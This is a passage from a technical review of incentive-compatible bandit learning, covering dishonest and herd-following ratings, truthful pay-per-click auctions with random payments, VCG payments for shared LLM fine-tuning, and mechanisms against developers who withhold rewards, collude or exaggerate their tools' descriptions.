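The best sequence of lotteries is also hard to compute, and the running time of the 2020 algorithm grows exponentially with the number of options, K. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order*, reduce the running time to order K log K. Their method requires that the options expected to do worse than the default can be ranked so that each is at least as likely as the next to exceed any given reward. They also add hidden exploration, so that users have a reason to follow the advice as well as a guarantee about its quality. Both papers assume that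 trying an option once reveals its value permanently, which is more realistic for a fixed price than for a restaurant meal, since meals can vary between visits.

### A first user who lies

All these schemes assume that the platform sees the rewards users receive. A review site sees only what they write. In the worked example, suppose the first user gets 0.8 but falsely reports 0.2 with probability q. When option 1 is good, the platform now sends later users to option 2 with probability q + (1 − q)p, so the advice is worth following only if

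q + (1 − q)p ≤ ½.

When p = ¼, this holds for q up to ⅓, but when p = ½, it holds only if the first user never lies. If a platform explores less than it could, users therefore still have reason to follow its advice even when some reports are false.

A false report still harms later users. Suppose option 1 is worth 0.8 and p is ¼. Later users get 0.7 on average if the first user reports honestly, but if the first user falsely reports 0.2, they all choose option 2 and get 0.4.

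The guarantee covers following the advice, but the scheme doesn't discourage the first user from lying. He has already received his 0.8, and his report affects only other people. He neither gains nor loses by being honest, so even the slightest benefit from lying would make lying his better choice. The diner who wants an easier table next week would report 0.2 every time. Then q equals 1, and the platform recommends option 2 whatever option 1 is worth. Later users who understand this will ignore the advice and choose option 1, which is worth 0.5 on average. Those who don't will follow the advice and get 0.1 less on average.

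A friend of the owner might lie in the other direction and report 0.8 after getting 0.2. If he does so with probability r, and p is again ¼, advice to take option 2 remains worth following up to r = ⅔. Above that, the recommendation is too likely to be exploration. The false report sends three-quarters of later users to an option worth 0.2.

The full algorithm is harder to manipulate than this example because it collects several reports before choosing a favourite. But it keeps that favourite until it has finished sampling option 2, so a group that supplies most of the early reports could control the advice for the whole stage.

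The later schemes have the same weakness. Bahar and colleagues' rule compares each lottery with the default's reported reward, so after a false report of 0.2 the platform could send everyone to option 2 and appear to benefit them. Exp4.S, like the upper-confidence-bound rule, limits regret only as measured by the rewards people report. To give users a reason to report honestly, the platform would have to add something that depends on the report, such as the payments in the advertising auctions discussed next.

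### Honest ratings that follow the crowd

Ratings can also be biased when nobody gains from them and nobody misreports. In an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, forum posts were more likely to attract upvotes if the site added one as soon as the post appeared. Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, cite this result and ask whether a learner can still find the best option when people lean towards the ratings they have already seen.

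In their first model, the chance of a thumbs-up depends on the option's true satisfaction rate θ and its average rating so far, ρ. A simple case is

wθ + (1 − w)ρ,

where w is the weight that people give to their own experience. If the average settles at ρ, then ρ must equal wθ + (1 − w)ρ, and so ρ = θ. Copying slows the average down but does not change where it ends up. With other formulas the average may settle somewhere else, but a learner that knows the formula can work back to θ.

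Tang and Ho change the margins in the upper-confidence-bound rule to suit this model, and prove that regret is sublinear if earlier ratings do not influence people too strongly. In the simple case, if w is at least ½, regret is of order √(T log T), as it would be without copying. If w is ¼, the learner needs 16 times as many ratings to halve its margin, instead of the usual four times.

Their second model has a small change with large consequences. People now give more weight to earlier ratings when there are more of them. A user treats his own experience as worth m ratings, so after n ratings with average ρ, the chance of a thumbs-up is

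(mθ + nρ) / (m + n).

With m = 10, the user's own experience counts for half after ten ratings and for 1 per cent after 990. Early ratings therefore have a lasting effect. The average still converges, but to a random value that follows a beta distribution with parameters mθ and m(1 − θ).

In the opening example, options A and B satisfy 60 and 50 per cent of users. With m = 10, B's average ends up above A's about 32 per cent of the time, even with unlimited ratings of both. Studying the order of the ratings does not reliably reveal the better option, because all the ratings together carry only a finite amount of information about θ. Tang and Ho prove that no bandit algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in this model. Honest users who follow the crowd can therefore do as much lasting harm as users who consistently lie. Which model describes real users is an empirical question that the theorems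 do not settle.

As a partial remedy, Tang and Ho propose hiding earlier ratings from the first T^α of T users, where α is between 0 and 1, while the platform runs an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule on their feedback. For the remaining users, the platform shows the ratings again and recommends the option it chose most often in the first phase. With a million users and α = ½, only the first 1,000 would see no ratings. This gives sublinear regret, assuming that people who see no earlier ratings report their own experience accurately. Tang and Ho call the scheme a toy example.

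A platform that strictly practised hidden exploration would get this benefit anyway, since its users see only the recommendation. Review sites usually show ratings next to the recommendation, which makes it harder to persuade people to explore and lets early ratings influence later ones.

### Payments that inflate the rating

A platform can instead pay people to explore, for instance by offering a discount at an untried restaurant. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* points out that this may attract unrepresentative users. Paid medical trials may appeal more to poorer patients, and discounts to price-sensitive customers.

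Payment may also change the rating, an effect known as reward drift. A diner who paid half price may rate his meal more generously than he would have at full price, without meaning to mislead. How much this matters depends largely on whether the payments stop.

Suppose the platform already knows that A satisfies 60 per cent of users, and offers ten people a discount to try B. B's true rate is 50 per cent, but the discount raises its share of thumbs-up to 70 per cent. B now looks better than A, so the platform recommends it and no longer needs the discount. If ratings given without the discount match B's true rate, ten of them bring B's average down to 60 per cent, and after a few more the platform returns to A. The mistake adds little more than 1 to the platform's regret. Unlike the false low ratings in the opening example, inflated ratings lead to more visits, and the ratings from those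 visits correct the error.

If the platform pays for every visit to B, however, the average stays near 0.7 and the learner never detects its error. Recording which ratings came from paid visits would reveal the difference, as long as some people also try B at full price.

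## Auctions that must learn while advertisers bid

Unlike a review site, an advertising platform charges the people who report to it, so it can make lying cost them money. In a pay-per-click auction, advertisers bid by stating what a click is worth to them, and they pay only when someone clicks. The platform must show each advertisement to learn how often people click on it. Advertisers want many clicks at a low price, and they misreport when they bid something other than a click's true value to them. "Incentive-compatible" here means that truthful bidding is best for each advertiser.

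*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) models the auction as a bandit problem in which each advertiser is an arm. Every advertiser submits one bid at the start. In each of T rounds, the platform shows one advertisement and sees whether the user clicks, and after the last round it collects the payments. An advertiser's profit is her value per click times her clicks, minus her payment. The best arm is the advertisement with the highest value per click times click rate. Regret excludes payments because they only move money from the advertisers to the platform.

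### What a truthful price depends on

Suppose the platform already knows the click rates. Advertiser A values a click at $1.00 and gets a click on 10 per cent of showings, while advertiser B values a click at $0.50 and gets one on 12 per cent. Showing A's ad is worth 10 cents on average and showing B's is worth 6, so the platform shows A's. It charges her the lowest bid at which she would still have won, which is 0.06/0.10 = $0.60 per click. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she has no reason to misstate her value.

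More generally, let C(x) be the number of clicks an advertiser would get by bidding x, with the other bids fixed. Roger Myerson's work on auctions from 1981 implies that truthful bidding can be best only if C never falls as x rises. If an advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing, then one who bids b must pay

b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x) dx.

For example, suppose an advertiser would get 20 clicks at any bid below $0.40 and 100 clicks at any higher bid. If she bids $1.00, the integral is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 68, so she pays $32. That is $0.40 for each of the 80 clicks she gained by bidding above the threshold. To calculate this payment, the platform must know that she would have had 20 clicks at a bid below $0.40.

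### Why this restricts exploration

A platform that is still learning often cannot know this. For example, advertisers A and B might compete in an auction with two rounds, where B has bid $0.50. If A bids more than B, the platform shows A in both rounds. If A bids less, the platform shows B in the first round, and in the second it shows B again if the user clicked and A if not. A bids $1.00 and gets two clicks.

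If A had bid below $0.50, B would have got the first round. If the user had then clicked on B's advertisement, A would have got no clicks, so she now owes $1.00 for gaining two. If the user had not clicked, A would still have got the second round and its click, so she owes only $0.50 for gaining one more. The platform cannot tell which payment is right because it never showed B's advertisement.

Guessing does not work either. If the platform always charges $0.50, an advertiser who values clicks at $0.40 may do better by overbidding. When B's advertisement would have got a click, she gets nothing by bidding truthfully, but overbidding would have got her two clicks worth $0.80 for $0.50. If the platform always charges $1.00, an advertiser who values clicks at $0.60 makes a profit of $0.20 by bidding truthfully. When B's advertisement would not have got a click, she could have bid low and got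 one click for free, a profit of $0.60.

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins require that an advertiser never regret bidding truthfully, whatever the others bid and whatever users would have clicked on. This is stricter than requiring the auction to be strategyproof on average over clicks, and it means advertisers need no beliefs about click rates.

The difficulty arises when the bids affect which advertisement the platform shows in a round and the result of that round affects later choices. For two advertisers, the paper proves that a deterministic truthful auction can have no such rounds, so the platform must ignore the bids when choosing the advertisement for any round it will learn from. The proof assumes that only the ratio between the bids matters, that small changes to a bid generally don't change the platform's choice, and that an advertiser with no value for clicks pays nothing.

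An upper-confidence-bound rule breaks this condition because it weights its estimates by the bids and learns from every result. A simple two-phase auction satisfies it. The platform first shows each of k advertisers for free the same number of times, about k^(−2/3)·T^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3). It then multiplies each advertiser's clicks by her bid and gives all the remaining rounds to the one with the highest score.

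With a million rounds and two advertisers, each gets about 15,000 free showings. If A gets 1,500 clicks and B gets 1,800, their scores are 1,500 and 900. A wins and pays 900/1,500 = $0.60 for each later click, the same price as when the platform knew the click rates. Bids don't affect the first phase, and new clicks don't affect the platform's choices in the second, so the platform has all the data it needs to set the price.

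### The cost in regret

Separating the phases increases regret. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins prove that any deterministic auction that explores without regard to bids has worst-case regret of at least order k^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Ordinary bandit algorithms achieve order T^(1/2) for a fixed number of arms, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, a regret of T^(2/3) is 10,000, an average loss per round of 1 per cent of the highest possible value of a click. A regret of T^(1/2) is 1,000, or 0.1 per cent per round.

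To see where T^(2/3) comes from, suppose two advertisers both value a click at 1, and their click rates are 0.50 and 0.51. Telling these rates apart takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 showings. An auction that explores much less may show the wrong advertisement in a large share of the million rounds and lose 0.01 each time. But because bids cannot affect exploration, an auction that explores this much must do so even when one advertiser values clicks half as much as the other. If both click rates are 0.5, each showing of the lower bidder's advertisement then loses 0.25. The total loss is in the thousands either way. An ordinary bandit algorithm can use the bids, so it would soon stop showing the lower bidder's advertisement.

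The difference is even larger when one advertiser is clearly the best, because ordinary regret grows only like log T while the auction's regret still grows like a power of T.

Devanur and Kakade independently reached the T^(2/3) bound for two advertisers, using an almost identical two-phase auction. *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010) points out that they measured the revenue the search engine loses, while Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins measured the value lost from clicks.

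With three or more advertisers, the bound for truthful auctions also assumes that changing one advertiser's bid never moves a round from one of the other advertisers to another. The paper's 2013 version left open whether the bound holds without this assumption. The bound may not apply to real platforms, since the auction that Google and Bing used at the time was not designed to make truthful bidding the best strategy.

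### Random payments

The two-phase auction never learns from rounds in which bids affect the outcome. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, let the platform learn from such rounds by randomising the payments. The platform occasionally runs the whole auction as if an advertiser had bid less, so it observes the result of that lower bid instead of having to guess it.

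1. Each advertiser submits a bid b.
2. With probability 1 − λ, the platform leaves her bid alone. With probability λ, it replaces the bid with a random lower one.
3. The platform runs its learning algorithm once, using these bids.
4. It charges her b per click. If it lowered her bid, it also pays her a rebate of b/λ per click.

This works because the integral in Myerson's formula equals b times the average of C(x) over bids spread evenly between 0 and b. One run at a random lower bid therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the integral. The platform makes this estimate only a fraction λ of the time, so it divides the rebate by λ. Lowering bids at random also changes how many clicks an advertiser can expect at each bid. To correct for this, the platform sets the lowered bid to b·γ^(1/(1−λ)), where γ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is small, the lowered bids are spread almost evenly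 between 0 and b.

The advertiser in the example would get 20 clicks with a bid below $0.40 and 100 with a bid above it. If λ is 0.01, she pays $100 for 100 clicks in 99 auctions out of 100. In the remaining auction, the platform lowers her bid and pays her a net $1,980 if the lowered bid is below $0.40 and $9,900 if it isn't. Her average payment is about $32, which matches the formula, but the standard deviation is about $780.

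Randomly lowering bids adds at most λ·n·T to regret, where n is the number of advertisers and a click is worth at most 1. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins set λ = 1/T, so the added regret is at most n. Total regret is then of order √(n·T·log T), about the same as an ordinary bandit algorithm's.

### What the guarantee assumes

The learning algorithm must never give an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid. Upper-confidence-bound rules meet this condition only on average over users' clicks, so under them truthful bidding is best only on average over those clicks and the platform's random choices. For example, suppose there are two rounds, and either of two advertisements would get no click if shown in the first round but would get one if shown in the second. An advertiser could then gain by bidding low, because it would lose the first round and the platform would show its advertisement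 in the second.

The paper introduces an algorithm called NewCB to get a stronger guarantee. The advertisers take turns, and the platform drops an advertiser once the upper limit on the product of her bid and click rate falls below another advertiser's lower limit. A dropped advertiser's turns go to a remaining advertiser, and the platform ignores the results of those turns. With NewCB and random payments, truthful bidding is best on average over the platform's random choices, for any pattern of clicks fixed in advance. The regret bound also requires click rates to stay constant.

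Truthful bidding depends on the demanding assumption that advertisers care only about their average profit. An advertiser who bids her value, and whose bid the platform leaves alone, pays that full value for every click, so all her expected profit comes from the rare rebate. If she ignores that small chance, she will bid below her value, as she would in an auction where winners pay their bids. She is safe from a loss, since she never pays more than her bid per click. In an earlier scheme by Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, which was truthful on average over clicks, a charge could be as high as her bid times (4n)^T.

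The platform takes on most of the risk. With λ = 1/T and a million rounds, an advertiser who bids $1.00 and still gets 100,000 clicks after the platform lowers her bid is owed $100 billion. The chance that the platform lowers her bid is only one in a million, but no platform could credibly promise to pay that much. Setting λ = 1/√T would reduce the rebate to $100 million and raise the chance to one in a thousand. For a fixed number of advertisers, worst-case regret would still be of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, but the platform would lose the much lower regret that is possible when one advertiser is clearly best.

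Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins acknowledge that revenue may be very low or negative, and suggest spreading the risk over many independent auctions. Wilkens and Sivan later proved that no general method of this kind has a better worst-case trade-off between variable payments and lost value than theirs. A method designed for one learning algorithm might still do better.

### Charging for influence over a model

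Similar payments can apply when several groups share one language model and each wants to shape its behaviour. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider departments of a company, or hospitals in a city, that share the cost of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores possible answers. The provider then trains the model θ that maximises

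w₁v₁(θ) + … + wₙvₙ(θ) − D(θ),

where wᵢ is the size of group i, vᵢ(θ) is the average score its reward model gives to the model's answers, and D(θ) is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, if a group gives every answer a positive score and the scores are not all equal, some misreport is better for it than the truth, whatever the others report. For instance, the group can exaggerate its preferences by understating its score for the answer it likes least, which pushes training towards the answers it prefers.

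Their remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, in which each group pays for its externality, the loss its presence causes everyone else. Suppose a provider can train three models for a legal department and a marketing department, and all three have the same penalty D. The values below are each department's size times its average score.

| Model | Legal | Marketing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
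| Cautious | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Balanced | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Lively | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If both are honest, the provider trains the balanced model. Without Legal, it would have trained the lively one. Marketing values the balanced model at 6 and the lively one at 9, so Legal pays the difference, 3, and has a net benefit of 4. If Legal claims that the balanced model is worth only 5 to it, the provider trains the cautious model, which is worth 10 to Legal. But that model is worth only 2 to Marketing, so Legal pays 7 and its net benefit falls to 3.

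More generally, a group's net benefit is its own value plus everyone else's, minus what the others would have had without it. The group cannot affect that last amount, so it does best when the provider maximises the true total, and the provider can do that only if the group reports honestly. The rule is strategyproof for both scores and sizes. For common choices of the penalty, any other strategyproof payment differs from this one only by an amount the group's own report cannot change.

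If errors in measuring the reported scores are at most ε, a group of size w can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores. For a department of ten people and errors of up to 0.05, the limit is 1, which is a quarter of Legal's net benefit in the example.

Computing the payments takes one extra training run per group, because the provider must find out what model it would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this computation. The provider can compare only the intermediate versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the provider paying some groups.

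They tested the payments on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, with two simulated groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. To save training, they blended models trained for each group and chose the best blend. A group that overstated its size or exaggerated its differences from the other group got a model it liked better, but the payments outweighed the gain in every case. So without the payments, a group can gain by lying even when the reward models are real. The tests are weaker evidence of how real departments would behave, since the team tried only two kinds of lie and no actual money was at stake.

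The groups in this model also know what they want from the start, so the provider has nothing to explore. Adding learning weakens the guarantee. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) cites a study of learning from numerical feedback in which these payments make honesty optimal only asymptotically, as data grows. It also notes that people often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to score either one, whereas Sun and colleagues' payments require numerical scores that convert into money.

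### Could this work for ordinary ratings?

In an advertising auction, the platform records clicks itself, so an advertiser who lies about her value does not corrupt the estimated click rates. She could pay people to click on a competitor's advertisement, but that is a separate fraud that truthful pricing does not address. With a chatbot, by contrast, the company's only evidence of satisfaction is the user's rating, so a false rating directly corrupts the estimate.

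The company can use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments without verifying anyone's satisfaction, but it must charge people for influence. Most people who press thumbs-up would stop if it cost them money. Computing the exact payments for a million raters would also take a million extra training runs. Some schemes avoid charging people by giving accurate raters more influence.

Even if the company could charge, the payments would not stop an attacker with money. The rule treats his wish for a false answer as a legitimate preference and charges him only for the losses others report. In Hillel and colleagues' attack, probably nobody else would have reported a preference about the invented animal, so he would pay only for moving the model away from its starting point.

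Duplicate accounts are a further problem. Suppose the legal department registers as two departments, and each claims that the cautious model is worth 10 and the others nothing. The cautious model wins with a total of 22, and it would still win with 12 if either account dropped out. Neither account changes the outcome on its own, so the legal department gets its favourite model for free.

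## Developers who withhold rewards, misdescribe their tools or enter copies

A developer that does a task for the learner can mislead it in more ways than an advertiser, who cannot hide how many clicks her advertisement got. The developer can deliver less than it could and keep the saving, overstate what its tool can do, or enter the same tool several times.

Researchers study these problems using bandit models in which each arm has an owner with its own interests. Their examples are mostly contractors, online sellers and restaurants. Applying these models to AI tools and model providers is an interpretation, though the incentives look similar.

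### Keeping part of the reward

In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) let the developer control how much reward the learner gets. When the learner chooses a developer, that developer receives a reward between 0 and 1, keeps some of it and passes on the rest, which is all the learner sees. For example, a model provider might answer some requests with a cheaper model than the one it could use, and keep the savings.

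Suppose developers A, B and C produce average rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If they pass on everything, a learner with low regret soon settles on A and gets about 0.9 a round. If they compete, A needs to pass on only slightly more than 0.7 to keep being chosen. A then keeps nearly 0.2 a round, while B and C get almost nothing.

All three developers can do better by passing on almost none of their rewards. The learner then has no reason to prefer any of them. If it chooses each a third of the time, A keeps an average of 0.3 a round, B 0.23 and C 0.13.

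The learner's regret stays low because it depends only on the rewards that developers pass on. If no developer passes on any rewards, the learner would also have earned nothing by choosing a single developer throughout.

Braverman and colleagues prove that such collusion can be an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers any algorithm that keeps regret low for every possible sequence of rewards, such as EXP3, which picks arms at random with probabilities based on past rewards. In the simplest case, two developers each always produce a reward of 1 and can see how much the other passes on. Each passes on nothing until the other passes on something, and from then on passes on everything. If one developer breaks the agreement, the learner will mostly choose its rival unless the first developer passes on nearly everything too. Breaking the agreement therefore gains a developer at most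 the learner's regret plus 1, which is negligible over many rounds.

Collusion is harder when developers can see only whom the learner chose, but they can still try to be chosen equally often. Each passes on a tiny amount of its reward, and passes on more when the learner is less likely to choose it next. A low-regret learner favors the larger amounts, which evens out the developers' shares. A developer that falls too far behind starts passing on everything. If the learner's regret is of order √T, the learner's total income over T rounds is then of order T^(3/4) for a fixed number of developers. Ignoring constants, the learner would receive about 32,000 over a million rounds, compared with 900,000 from an honest A.

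With K developers, this collusion works if the gap between the best two averages is at most 1/K of the highest. Here the gap is 0.2 and the limit is 0.9/3 = 0.3. If B's average were 0.5, A would rather compete, because it would keep 0.4 a round instead of the 0.3 from an equal share. Two developers can collude whatever their averages are by dividing the rounds unequally.

These results show that a bad equilibrium exists, but developers may not find it. When developers cannot see one another's payments, each has to calculate its chance of being chosen in the next round, which requires detailed knowledge of the learner's algorithm. Braverman and colleagues also leave open whether a low-regret learner could do well in some other equilibrium.

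### Charging the second-best price

A learner can guard against withheld rewards by setting a price in advance, as in a second-price auction. Braverman and colleagues first assume that each developer knows its own average reward.

1. The learner chooses each developer once and asks it to pass on an amount equal to its average reward.
2. It tells the developer that paid most what the second-highest payment was. It then chooses that developer for nearly all the remaining rounds, as long as it passes on exactly that amount each time. A developer that does so gets one further round in which it can keep everything.
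3. The learner chooses each of the others once more. Finally, it gives every developer a few extra rounds, again letting it keep everything. A developer that paid w in the first step gets u + log w extra rounds on average, where u is 1 minus the logarithm of the lowest average.

In the example, A pays 0.7 a round and keeps 0.2. The learner receives about 6,990 over 10,000 rounds. If B claimed 0.95, it would win but have to pay 0.9 a round, which is more than it earns. If A claimed less than 0.7, it would lose the work and the 0.2 a round it keeps.

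The extra rounds give even C, which has no chance of winning, a reason to be honest. If C pays 0.6 in the first step instead of 0.4, it gets log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 more extra rounds, which are worth 0.16 to it, less than the additional 0.2 it paid. If C pays too little, the rounds it loses are worth more to it than the amount it saves.

Each developer therefore does best by reporting its true average, whatever the others do, but one developer could still bribe another to misreport. If B reports 0.4 instead of 0.7, it loses only about 0.09, while the price A pays falls by 0.3 in almost every round. A saves about 3,000 over 10,000 rounds, so it could easily compensate B.

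The learner cannot guarantee itself much more than B's 0.7, because it does not know A's average and A can imitate a weaker developer. Suppose the learner wanted to capture half the gap between B and the best developer, whatever the best developer's average. If that average were 0.75, the learner would have to choose the best developer in at least half the rounds, since nobody else can provide more than 0.7. A developer averaging 0.80 could imitate one averaging 0.75 and keep 0.05 more each time it was chosen, so the learner would have to leave it at least the profit it could make that way. To capture half the larger gap as well, the learner would have to choose this developer in at least 75 per cent of rounds. By the same reasoning, the minimum is 92 per cent for an average of 0.85 and 104 per cent for 0.90, which is impossible. Braverman and colleagues use a longer sequence of averages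 to prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee the second-highest average plus any fixed fraction of the gap.

The learner can do better if some developers are honest by nature, even if it cannot identify them. With a modified mechanism, it gets about the highest average among the honest developers or the second-highest among the strategic ones, whichever is greater. If A were honest, the learner would get about 0.9.

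If developers don't know their own average rewards, the learner can first let them work for about T^(2/3) rounds and keep all the rewards while they learn those averages. Either way, all the learning happens at the start, so the mechanism fails if a developer's quality later changes. This is a serious limitation for AI tools, which developers update often.

### When developers cannot pay more than they earn

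The first step can require a developer to pass on more than it has just received. If A earns 1 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, it may have to pass on 0.9 after earning nothing. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) rules this out. In its model, a developer can hide a success but cannot invent one, as an online shop can conceal a sale from an advertiser but not fabricate one. The paper reports that Braverman and colleagues' mechanism has regret of order T^(2/3) under this restriction.

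In their alternative, the learner tries the developers in turn and drops the weaker ones, much as NewCB drops advertisers. It compares the average amounts they have passed on, allowing a margin of √(2 log T / n) after n tries, as in Slivkins's upper-confidence-bound rule. The last remaining developer then gets the rest of the work, as long as the amounts it passes on don't fall clearly below the second-highest average.

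At the end, the learner pays bonuses. Apart from a small correction, the winner receives

n × (its average payment − the second-highest average),

where n is the number of times the learner chose it. Each loser receives about

16 log T / (the leader's average payment − its own).

A winning developer that withholds 0.1 of its reward each round gains nothing, because its bonus shrinks by the same amount. A losing developer that withholds rewards looks worse, so the learner drops it sooner and pays it a smaller bonus. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that passing on all rewards is best for each developer at every point, whatever the others do.

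The early exits keep the bonuses small because a developer that withholds rewards shortens its own trial. If developers knew that the learner would try each of them a fixed number of times, they could withhold rewards throughout, and the bonus needed to prevent this would grow with the length of the trial.

With the same three developers over a million rounds, if the observed averages match the true ones, the learner drops C after about 440 tries and B after about 2,760. Developer A passes on 0.9 a round and gets back 0.2 as a bonus, or about 199,000 in all. B's bonus is about 1,100 in total and C's about 440. After bonuses, the learner keeps about 698,000, only 1,700 less than if it had received 0.7 in every round.

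This is why the regret bound uses the second-best developer as its benchmark even though everyone is honest. The learner receives A's full 0.9 but has to return 0.2 of it to keep the developers honest, so regret measured against 0.9 would grow in proportion to T.

Regret measured against the second-best average is of order log T divided by the gaps between developers. These include the gaps between the best developer and each of the others, as in an ordinary bandit problem, and the gaps between the second-best developer and those below it. The latter matter because the learner needs an accurate estimate of B's average to bill A correctly. When the gaps are very small, regret is at worst of order √(K·T·log T), or √(T·log T) for a fixed number of developers.

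Developers can still bribe each other. If A pays B to pass on only 0.5, the second-highest average falls to 0.5, and A's bonus rises by 0.2 for every round it works. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that the learner's revenue hardly changes if developers withhold very little in total. If they withhold more, the guarantee refers to the second-highest average that developers pass on, which may be well below the true one.

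### Developers that mainly want the work

Some developers care more about how often the learner chooses them than about keeping part of the reward, perhaps because they earn a fixed fee per task. If they care only about being chosen, they lose nothing by passing on the full reward. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Feng, Parkes and Xu showed in 2020 that several standard bandit algorithms earn close to the best developer's average in this case. The 2020 result assumes a budget that limits manipulation.

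Many developers will value both the work and the rewards they keep. Ben Yahmed and colleagues also describe research by Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins on encouraging such developers to perform well. If the developers know about the competition, some standard algorithms remain reliable under further assumptions. If they don't, the proposed mechanism needs at least one truthful developer, whose results the learner can use to put pressure on the rest.

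### Excluding developers whose claims are too high

A developer that wants more work can also exaggerate how well its tool suits each request. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*. In each round, every developer describes its tool to the learner as a list of d numbers. The learner calculates each tool's expected reward as a weighted sum of its numbers. It then chooses one developer and sees the true reward plus random noise. Developers can falsify the description but not the reward.

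A learner that always trusts the descriptions gives every developer a reason to exaggerate as much as possible. All the tools then look equally good, and the learner can do no better than choose at random. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that such a learner has linear regret in every Nash equilibrium, even if it knows the correct weights, unless the problem is so easy that choosing at random would do well.

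Their remedy uses a threat from the theory of repeated games called a grim trigger, in which one player's cheating ends cooperation for good. In the Greedy Grim Trigger Mechanism, the learner knows the weights and always chooses the developer whose description promises most. For each developer, it adds up the rewards promised in the rounds when it chose that developer, and the rewards it actually saw. After n such rounds, it permanently excludes the developer if

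total promised > total observed + 2√(n log T).

Suppose A honestly promises 0.9 in every round, and B, whose true average is 0.7, promises 0.91. The learner chooses B, and after n rounds B's promises exceed its results by about 0.21n. With T = 10,000, this gap passes the margin after about 835 rounds. The learner then excludes B and returns to A, having lost 0.2 per round, or 167 in total.

Truthful reporting is an approximate equilibrium because, if everyone else is honest, a developer who exaggerates can gain at most √T rounds of work, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If all developers are honest, the learner's regret is at most 1/T, because it picks the best developer every time unless it wrongly excludes a developer.

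Developers might settle on some other equilibrium, and exploit the margin by exaggerating a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in any exact Nash equilibrium the learner's regret is still at most of order

K²·√(K·T·log T).

The factor K² accounts for rounds in which the best developer is missing because the learner has already excluded it. It makes the guarantee weak when there are many developers. Ignoring constants, the formula gives nearly 1.2 million for ten developers and a million rounds, which is more than the learner could lose. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the factor is larger than necessary, but have not proved a better one.

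### Noise, sabotage and wrongful exclusion

Permanent exclusion is a harsh penalty for failing a test based on noisy results. Kleine Buening and colleagues put the chance of wrongly excluding an honest developer at no more than 1/T², where T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 rounds, that is 1 in 100 million. Even if that risk applied separately in every round, the total would be at most 1 in 10,000.

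The wide margin that protects honest developers also protects dishonest ones. With half the margin, the system would catch B after about 209 rounds instead of 835. But for noise of the assumed size, the bound on the probability of wrongly excluding an honest developer in any one round would rise to 1 in 100.

The low risk also depends on the noise averaging out to zero, which sabotage would prevent. Suppose the rewards are users' ratings. After choosing A 1,000 times, the learner should have about 900 thumbs-up, and it excludes A if the count falls short by more than about 190. A rival that could turn 200 of those into thumbs-down would get A permanently excluded. Developers have an obvious motive to do this, as the attacks on Chatbot Arena's ranking suggest. Exclusion is much safer when the learner can measure the result itself, for example by running tests on a program that a coding tool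 has written.

Honest overconfidence is another problem. If B sincerely believed that its tool was worth 0.91, the learner would exclude it just as quickly. A developer needs a good estimate of its tool's performance before entering, which a new company may not have.

The test can also miss a developer that sometimes understates its value. For example, a tool might be worth 0.9 to half of users and 0.5 to the others, while a rival is worth 0.6 to everyone. If the first developer promises 0.7 every time, it wins every round and its total results match its promises. Half the users would have been better off with the rival, so regret grows in proportion to T. The theorems exclude such cases by assuming that developers never understate their value. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such manipulation is probably unavoidable without strong assumptions about the noise.

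### When the learner does not know the weights

In practice the learner would have to learn how much weight to give each feature, and exaggerated descriptions would distort those weights. A second version, the Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism, estimates a separate set of weights for each developer from that developer's own descriptions and results. A developer that doubles every number in its description gains little, because the learner will eventually halve the weights it uses for that developer. The learner can choose well even if it never finds the true weights.

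Because these estimates are uncertain, the learner adds up the lowest plausible reward promised by each of a developer's descriptions and excludes the developer only if this sum exceeds the highest plausible total of its results. For each description, the learner uses the weights it had estimated by that description's round. The latest weights would be useless for the test because the learner has fitted them to make the promises match the results.

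If everyone is honest, regret is of order d·√(K·T), ignoring logarithms. No developer can gain more than about that many rounds by lying. In any exact equilibrium, regret is at most K² times larger. An ordinary learner with honest descriptions can achieve regret of order d·√T, so the separate estimates increase regret by a factor of √K even when nobody lies.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in a simulation with five developers, who adjusted their descriptions after every 10,000 rounds to get more work. They compared the mechanism with LinUCB, a standard upper-confidence-bound rule that relies on such descriptions. LinUCB did better at first, when all the developers were honest. After 20 adjustments it did almost as badly as choosing at random, while the new mechanism's regret had changed little. Under the new mechanism, developers still falsified their descriptions but gained much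 less by it. The simulated developers improved their lies in small steps, so the test does not show how well the mechanism would work against a developer who had studied it.

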